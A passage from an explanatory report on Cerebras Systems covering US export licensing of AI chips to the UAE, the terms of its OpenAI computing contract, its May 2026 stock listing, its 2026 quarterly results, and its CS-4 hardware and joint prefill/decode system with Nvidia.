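- The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licences for remote use of controlled hardware by foreigners. BIS could then treat a login from Abu Dhabi much as it treats a shipment, which would remove the main licensing advantage of keeping G42's machines in the United States.

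The cloud-customer rule was still a proposal when Cerebras listed in May 2026. The House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January, but it had not become law.

### From the diffusion rule to licence-free chips

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world, with exceptions for close allies and limits on how much computing power most other countries could buy. The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025 that it would not enforce the framework.

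Cerebras still needed a licence to ship to the UAE after that announcement, because the October 2023 requirement remained. BIS also never formally rescinded the diffusion rule, which left companies unsure which rules applied (Mondaq, 2026). In May 2026 BIS issued guidance confirming that companies with Chinese parents still need a licence. In its prospectus that month, Cerebras said that BIS planned new rules but had not given details.

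The administration negotiated with Gulf states country by country. In May 2025 it signed an AI agreement with the UAE that reportedly allowed imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. That November, the US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they meet security and reporting requirements. Setting the limit in equivalents avoids counting a wafer as one chip, but the department gave no conversion rate. According to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*, the UAE's ambassador in Washington said the first chips under the May 2025 agreement arrived in May 2026.

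BIS went much further on July 10, 2026. Its rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), moved the UAE from country group D:4 to A:5, which has far easier access to US technology. The move does not by itself change the controls on advanced chips, according to Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE*. BIS kept the licence requirement for those chips but exempted a list of approved recipients.

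| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence? | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies | Yes | None |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | Yes | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | Yes | None |
| MGX, a state-backed investment firm | No, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | Not applicable |
| MBZUAI | Not on the list | Not applicable |

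The exemption depends on the recipient, so Cerebras can use it as freely as Nvidia can. Cerebras can now send a CS-3 to G42 without a licence if G42 or another approved organisation is the only user. Restrictions on dangerous uses and users still apply.

MBZUAI gains much less. The exemption for government agencies excludes state-owned corporations and organisations that work under government contracts or grants. The university could argue that it is an agency, but the exclusions make that risky to assume, so Cerebras presumably still depends on its existing licences to supply it. G42 can't order machines for the university, because every end user needs approval. MBZUAI was still not on the list in late August, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026). It could apply to join, and the commerce secretary would have 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary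 of state and the national security adviser.

G42's own exemption is temporary. BIS wants G42 and Core42 to "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, but does not define the phrase in the rule. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) gives the deadline as April 10, but the rule's text has April 6, which is 270 days after it took effect. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* also gives a period of 270 days. If the two companies miss the date, they have to apply again. Moving to the United States may not be enough, because the exemption expires automatically unless BIS issues a further notice.

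Eastmoney's *阿布扎比G42据悉考虑引入美国控股股东 以确保获得先进AI芯片* (2026) relays a press report that G42 was in early talks in September 2026 about taking on American companies as majority shareholders. G42 was also considering setting up a new company in the United States, and had made no final decision. The customer's ownership has thus become relevant to export licensing. Egan and colleagues note that the rule will also reduce the number of compulsory CFIUS filings for approved recipients when they invest in American businesses.

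### The dispute over selling to the Gulf

BIS justified the July rule chiefly by the UAE's value as an ally. It cited decades of cooperation against Iran, more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, and the UAE's help during Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). These are reasons to want good relations, but they don't show that chips will be safe in the UAE. For evidence of that, BIS relied on the UAE's own export controls and on the US export control officer it keeps there to monitor trade.

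Cerebras argues that licensing pushes customers towards suppliers in China, Europe and Israel, and favours American competitors with more influence in Washington. The risk is real for a small company with few customers, but so far there is little sign that Cerebras has lost Gulf business this way. MBZUAI became its largest customer in 2025, while the licence requirement was in force. Uncertainty about licences may have done more harm than the requirement itself, because a customer planning a data centre needs to know that the machines will arrive.

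Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, attacked the July rule and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about its risks to national security. Attention was also turning to the sentence favouring MGX. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had used a digital currency issued by a company linked to President Trump's family to pay for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance. MGX still has to apply for licences, but that is at best a partial defence of the rule, because BIS has already announced how it intends to treat the applications and gave no reason in the rule for singling out MGX.

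Other critics fear that China could get the computing power without receiving a chip, because G42 could rent its machines to customers in Beijing, as Mattone (2026) reports in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*. G42's past work with Chinese companies gives the concern some basis. Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, has called some of the commentary on the rule inaccurate, and that his company says the change will strengthen AI security.

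The critics have the stronger argument on renting, because the list of approved recipients controls who takes delivery of the machines but not who logs in to them from abroad. A licence lets BIS set security conditions for a particular shipment and revoke permission if the customer breaks them. The July rule attaches no such conditions to G42's place on the list, so unless other agreements impose them, BIS can put pressure on G42 mainly by threatening to remove it or let the exemption expire. If G42 did become an American company, US authorities could more easily investigate and punish violations, but they would still need a way to find out who was using the machines.

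## The OpenAI contract, the 2026 listing and the competition with Nvidia

Export licences apply to machines that Cerebras ships abroad, but a growing part of its business is selling access to machines it keeps. In August 2024 it opened an inference service, which runs models on wafers in data centres that it operates. Customers pay by the token or reserve capacity for months or years. According to Sacra's *OpenAI's side chip* (2026), the cloud business brought in $152 million in 2025, about 30 percent of revenue, up from nothing in 2023.

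Meta chose Cerebras to power its Llama API, through which outside developers use Meta's models. The first milestone of Cerebras's partnership with OpenAI was GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a coding model. Sacra dates it to February 2026 and reports a speed of more than 1,000 tokens per second. OpenAI later added the larger GPT-5.6 Sol, which runs at 750 tokens per second. The coding companies Cognition and Lovable also reserved capacity. Coding agents are a natural market for fast inference because they work through long chains of steps, and each step has to wait for the one before.

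Renting out computing takes far more capital than selling machines. G42 paid in advance for much of the hardware it bought, but a cloud provider has to buy the machines and secure the buildings before it earns anything. Cerebras spent $549 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, three times as much as a year earlier. The OpenAI contract requires such spending on a much larger scale.

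### What OpenAI and Cerebras agreed

OpenAI and Cerebras signed the agreement in December 2025 and announced it on January 14, 2026. OpenAI committed to 750 megawatts of computing, which Cerebras will build in stages through 2028 and host itself. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) put the value at more than $10 billion, citing people familiar with the matter. Cerebras's prospectus puts the value of the same 750 megawatts at more than $20 billion, or at least $27 million per megawatt.

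AI companies often measure such contracts in megawatts because electricity limits how much hardware a site can run. At 25 kilowatts per wafer, 750 megawatts could power at most 30,000 CS-3s. The real number would be lower, since cooling and memory servers need power too.

The right-hand column below gives the likely practical effect of a delay, which the contract does not always specify. The yearly schedule, the option and the size of the warrant come from Claw Times, which relayed a CNBC report on the listing documents.

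| Term | What it provides | Likely effect if Cerebras delivers late |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery schedule | 250 MW a year from 2026 to 2028 | Revenue arrives later, while rent and staff costs continue |
| Working-capital loan | $1 billion from OpenAI at 6% | Interest of up to $60 million a year falls due before the matching revenue |
| Share warrant | Up to 33.4 million non-voting shares, all of them only if OpenAI buys 2 GW | OpenAI may have to wait longer for its shares |
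| Option | A further 1.25 GW through 2030 | OpenAI has less reason to use it |
| Right to terminate | OpenAI can end the agreement | A delay could cost Cerebras the remaining orders |
| Ban on named competitors | Cerebras can't serve certain rivals of OpenAI | Fewer large buyers could take capacity that OpenAI gives up |

The right to terminate is the most dangerous of these terms. Late delivery alone would mostly postpone revenue, but termination could leave Cerebras with long leases and thousands of machines built for one customer, and the ban would rule out some of the companies most likely to want them. Cerebras lists failure to meet its obligations under the agreement among its main business risks.

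Cerebras has enough cash to repay OpenAI's loan easily, so the loan is less of a threat than it first looks. OpenAI paid it out in January 2026, according to The Energy Mag. At the end of June, Cerebras carried the loan on its balance sheet at $918 million and classed $736 million of that as a current liability, meaning one it expects to settle within a year. Much of the loan therefore has to be settled before most of the 750 megawatts exists. But Cerebras also had $8.6 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, mostly from its listing.

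The warrant works as a volume discount. To receive every share, OpenAI must buy 2 gigawatts, which is the initial 750 megawatts plus the full 1.25-gigawatt option. At the May 2026 offering price, the 33.4 million shares were worth about $6.2 billion. Two gigawatts at the initial price per megawatt would cost OpenAI at least $53 billion, so the discount is about 12 percent, ignoring whatever OpenAI pays to exercise the warrant. The discount grows if Cerebras's share price rises. This gives OpenAI a reason to want Cerebras to do well, though a much weaker one than its need to get computing on time.

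OpenAI and Cerebras also agreed to design future models and hardware together. This could help Cerebras with its shortage of on-chip memory if OpenAI designs some models to fit the wafer. The collaboration would also tie the chip's design more closely to one customer.

### Can Cerebras deliver on time?

In its second-quarter results, Cerebras (2026) reported more than 600 megawatts of data centre capacity running or under contract for delivery by the end of 2027. Under the yearly schedule, OpenAI should have 500 megawatts by then. If the two figures measure power in the same way, OpenAI will need about five-sixths of that capacity, leaving about 100 megawatts to serve all other cloud customers and absorb any delays. Cerebras says it also has a "pipeline" of possible sites measured in gigawatts, but these are far from being working data centres.

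Cerebras planned to increase its manufacturing capacity more than tenfold during 2026, with new lines at the contract manufacturers Flex, Sanmina and Rocket EMS. It also said it had secured the wafers it needs from TSMC. The chip's design makes it easier to increase production because the memory is on the wafer, so the chip doesn't need the high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging that were holding up GPU production.

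Cerebras is meanwhile renting capacity from others, presumably to serve customers before its own sites are ready. Renting may protect the contract, but chief financial officer Bob Komin expected it to take 10 to 15 percentage points off the cloud business's gross margin for the rest of 2026, according to Quartz (2026). The margin, on the company's adjusted measure, fell from about 53 percent in the first quarter to 42 percent in the second.

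### The AWS agreement

In March 2026 Cerebras signed a term sheet, or outline agreement, with Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company. AWS would offer Cerebras's fast inference to its customers. The companies had signed the detailed contract by Cerebras's first earnings call in June, MarketBeat (2026) reported.

Cerebras expects the service to open in the first quarter of 2027 on Amazon Bedrock, where AWS customers rent AI models. The deal appeals to Cerebras because AWS has a customer base that Cerebras could not build quickly by itself. But it gives Cerebras much less certainty than OpenAI's purchase commitment does. Cerebras leaves AWS out of its order backlog, according to Zhitongcaijing's *Cerebras Systems (CBRS.US) Q2 Conference Call*.

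### The May 2026 listing

The OpenAI contract made investors willing to pay much more for Cerebras. The company was valued at $8.1 billion in its autumn 2025 funding round and at about $23 billion in February 2026, when it raised another $1 billion privately. In April it filed to go public for the second time.

On May 13, 2026, Cerebras set the price at $185 a share and sold 30 million shares for $5.55 billion. It also gave the underwriters, the banks selling the shares, an option to buy 4.5 million more (Cerebras, 2026). They used it in full, which brought the total to $6.38 billion, or $6.23 billion after the banks' fees. The company described the sale as the largest listing ever by a semiconductor company, according to Converge Digest.

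Trading began the next day, and the shares closed at $311.07, 68 percent above the offering price. At the close, the 34.5 million shares were worth about $4.3 billion more than Cerebras had sold them for. Judging by the size of G42's stake, the company was worth roughly $40 billion at the offering price and nearly $70 billion at the first day's close.

Public investors received very little say in how Cerebras is run. The company has three classes of shares:

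- Class A shares, which the public bought, carry one vote each.
- Class B shares, which belong to earlier holders, carry 20 votes each.
- Class N shares carry no votes. G42's shares and OpenAI's warrant are in this class.

The 30 million Class A shares in the main offering made up roughly 14 percent of the company, but Class B holders kept about 99.2 percent of the votes. New shareholders can sell their shares if the company's reliance on a few customers worries them, but they have little power to change it.

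### Results for 2026

Cerebras's accounts are harder to read than most because it deducts from revenue the value of the warrants it gives customers. Its preferred measure, "core" revenue, adds that deduction back and removes data centre costs that it passes on to customers. The table's third-quarter figures come from Wheatley (2026), *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, and 24/7 Wall St. (2026), *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026*. Most of the first-quarter figures are the company's half-year results minus its second-quarter results.

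| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware revenue | $110.6 million | $54.1 million | $68.9 million |
| Cloud and other services | $82.8 million | $126.0 million | $141.9 million |
| Total revenue | $193.4 million | $180.1 million | $210.8 million |
| Cloud share of total | 43% | 70% | 67% |
| Core revenue | $191.3 million | $209.9 million | $230.9 million |
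| Core operating margin | −2% | −16% | −14% |

Third-quarter revenue beat analysts' forecast of $214.7 million on the core measure but missed it on the standard one, so press reports disagreed on whether the quarter was good. Cloud revenue was more than three and a half times its level a year earlier, while hardware revenue fell from $96.8 million to $68.9 million.

The warrants involve no cash payment, but they reduced Cerebras's hardware revenue by $28.0 million in the second quarter, leaving a gross profit of $1.0 million on hardware sales of $54.1 million. The company reported a net loss of $450.5 million for the quarter. Its costs included about $377 million in share payments to employees, many of them triggered by the listing. The core margins exclude these payments.

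Cerebras raised its forecast for full-year core revenue to between $940 million and $960 million. To reach it, the company needs at least $308 million in the fourth quarter, a third more than in the previous quarter. It also plans to more than triple its revenue in 2027, a goal that depends mainly on filling OpenAI's order.

### Did the dependence on a few customers fall?

Cerebras's second-quarter release does not break down revenue by customer, but it names OpenAI, G42, MBZUAI and AWS as the significant customers on which the company depends. The two Abu Dhabi customers, G42 and MBZUAI, together provided 86 percent of revenue in 2025. MBZUAI, the largest customer that year, bought machines for its own premises, and hardware has since fallen from about 70 percent of revenue to a third, so the two customers' combined share has very probably dropped a long way.

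At the end of June, Cerebras had an order backlog of $25.4 billion. If that includes the full OpenAI commitment of more than $20 billion, OpenAI accounts for about four-fifths of the backlog, and Cerebras has largely exchanged its earlier reliance on a major customer for another of about the same size. Chief executive Andrew Feldman has said only that OpenAI makes up a significant portion.

OpenAI carries different risks from G42. It is American, so selling it computing in the United States raises none of the foreign-ownership and export questions that came with G42. But OpenAI's advance was an interest-bearing loan, whereas the Abu Dhabi customers paid deposits. OpenAI's ability to pay also depends on its own growth and fundraising. Prior (2026) argued on December 5 in *OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras* that the relationship with OpenAI was moving Cerebras's shares more than any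 technology partnership.

Cerebras has also signed other large customers, announcing agreements with Oracle in October 2026 and Microsoft on November 12. Wheatley notes that the backlog had grown only to $26 billion, which added to suspicion that the recent deals were small. But that figure is from the end of September, before the Microsoft contract, which Feldman said was signed about a month before it was announced. He expects revenue from it to start in the first quarter of 2027. The size of the Microsoft deal is unknown until Cerebras reports a later backlog.

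### Nvidia, Groq and the CS-4

In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay about $20 billion for the technology of Groq, a start-up whose chips, like Cerebras's, keep a model's weights in on-chip SRAM. The deal gave Nvidia its own way to speed up decode, the stage of inference that generates tokens. Groq's chips are ordinary-sized, so a large model needs many of them. SambaNova and other start-ups also sell specialised inference chips, but none has a contract comparable to the one Cerebras has with OpenAI.

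Cerebras answered with the CS-4 in August 2026. Cerebras' *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster* describes a machine with three wafers instead of the CS-3's one. Each wafer receives twice as much power, which lets it run at a higher clock speed, and the power converters sit half a millimetre from the silicon. Customers can install the racks, power and cooling first and slide the computing modules in later, which Cerebras says cuts deployment from days to hours. Faster deployment could matter as much as computing speed, because Cerebras has to fill hundreds of megawatts of capacity on a deadline.

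The CS-4 also shortens the delay between wafers from about 5 microseconds to 2. The benefit is greatest for very large models. A model with 10 trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 5 terabytes and needs at least 114 wafers. Every token has to pass through all of them in turn:

- CS-3: 114 × 5 microseconds = 570 microseconds per token
- CS-4: 114 × 2 microseconds = 228 microseconds per token

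Cerebras advertises more than 1,000 tokens per second for models of this size, or less than 1,000 microseconds per token. At the old delay, transfers alone would have used more than half of that time. The CS-4 also doubles the bandwidth of the link off the wafer to roughly 300 gigabytes per second, which is still about a third of what a Blackwell GPU has for communicating with other GPUs. Because the memory per wafer hasn't grown, such a model would occupy at least 38 CS-4s, not counting the memory needed for users' prompts.

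### Nvidia GPUs for prefill, wafers for decode

On December 1, 2026, Cerebras and its largest rival announced a multiyear collaboration. The first version, as NVIDIA describes it, combines racks of 72 GB300 GPUs with CS-3 machines, and Nvidia's Dynamo software coordinates them. A request goes through the system as follows:

1. The GPUs read the prompt (prefill) and build the KV cache, the stored intermediate results for every token in it.
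2. The network copies the cache from the GPUs to the wafers.
3. The wafers write the answer one token at a time (decode), adding to the cache as they go.

Both groups of machines hold the model's weights, so only the cache has to move between them, once per request. This suits the limited bandwidth of the link off the wafer. In Llama 3.3 70B, the cache takes up about 0.33 megabytes per token at 16 bits, so a prompt of 96,000 tokens, the median that Xie and colleagues found for coding tools, produces about 31 gigabytes. One CS-3 link would receive that in a fifth of a second, and four wafers each receiving a quarter of it would take about a twentieth of a second.

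GPUs are a sensible choice for prefill because each weight read from memory is used for thousands of tokens at once, so the wafer's high bandwidth helps little and the cost of arithmetic matters more. Cerebras had already built a similar system with AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, and claims it delivers up to five times the throughput. If the whole gain came from moving prefill off the wafers, prefill must have been taking up to four-fifths of their time.

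Moving prefill elsewhere doesn't solve the memory problem, however, because the cache has to stay on the wafers throughout decode. Four wafers have about 36 gigabytes left after loading Llama 3.3 70B, so a single 96,000-token prompt would nearly fill them. To serve many such requests at once, an operator still has to add wafers or compress the cache.

In the design Cerebras now promotes with Nvidia, every customer who buys wafers for decode also needs GPUs for prefill. Cerebras's advertising of the CS-4 as "replacing hundreds of GPUs with a single wafer-scale chip" is therefore hard to accept as a general claim. A wafer can do the work of many GPUs in decode for users who will pay for speed, and Cerebras can still run whole models without GPUs. But Nvidia places the joint product in the "premium range" of the inference market, which leaves ordinary inference to GPUs alone. Operators can also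 switch the GPUs to other work when demand changes.

Nvidia gives up little by taking part, because it sells GPUs either way and keeps Groq's technology as an alternative for decode. Cerebras gets access to data centres that have already standardised on Nvidia equipment, but it now relies on a competitor for part of the product. Its work with AMD reduces that dependence somewhat.

The joint system was due on Cerebras's cloud before the end of 2026, and installation in customers' own data centres had begun. For 2027, the companies plan to pair Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin racks with the CS-4 and its successor, the CS-5. They are also looking at NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies' chips use Nvidia's fast GPU connections, but the benefit would be limited by how much Cerebras can increase the bandwidth of the wafer's own link.
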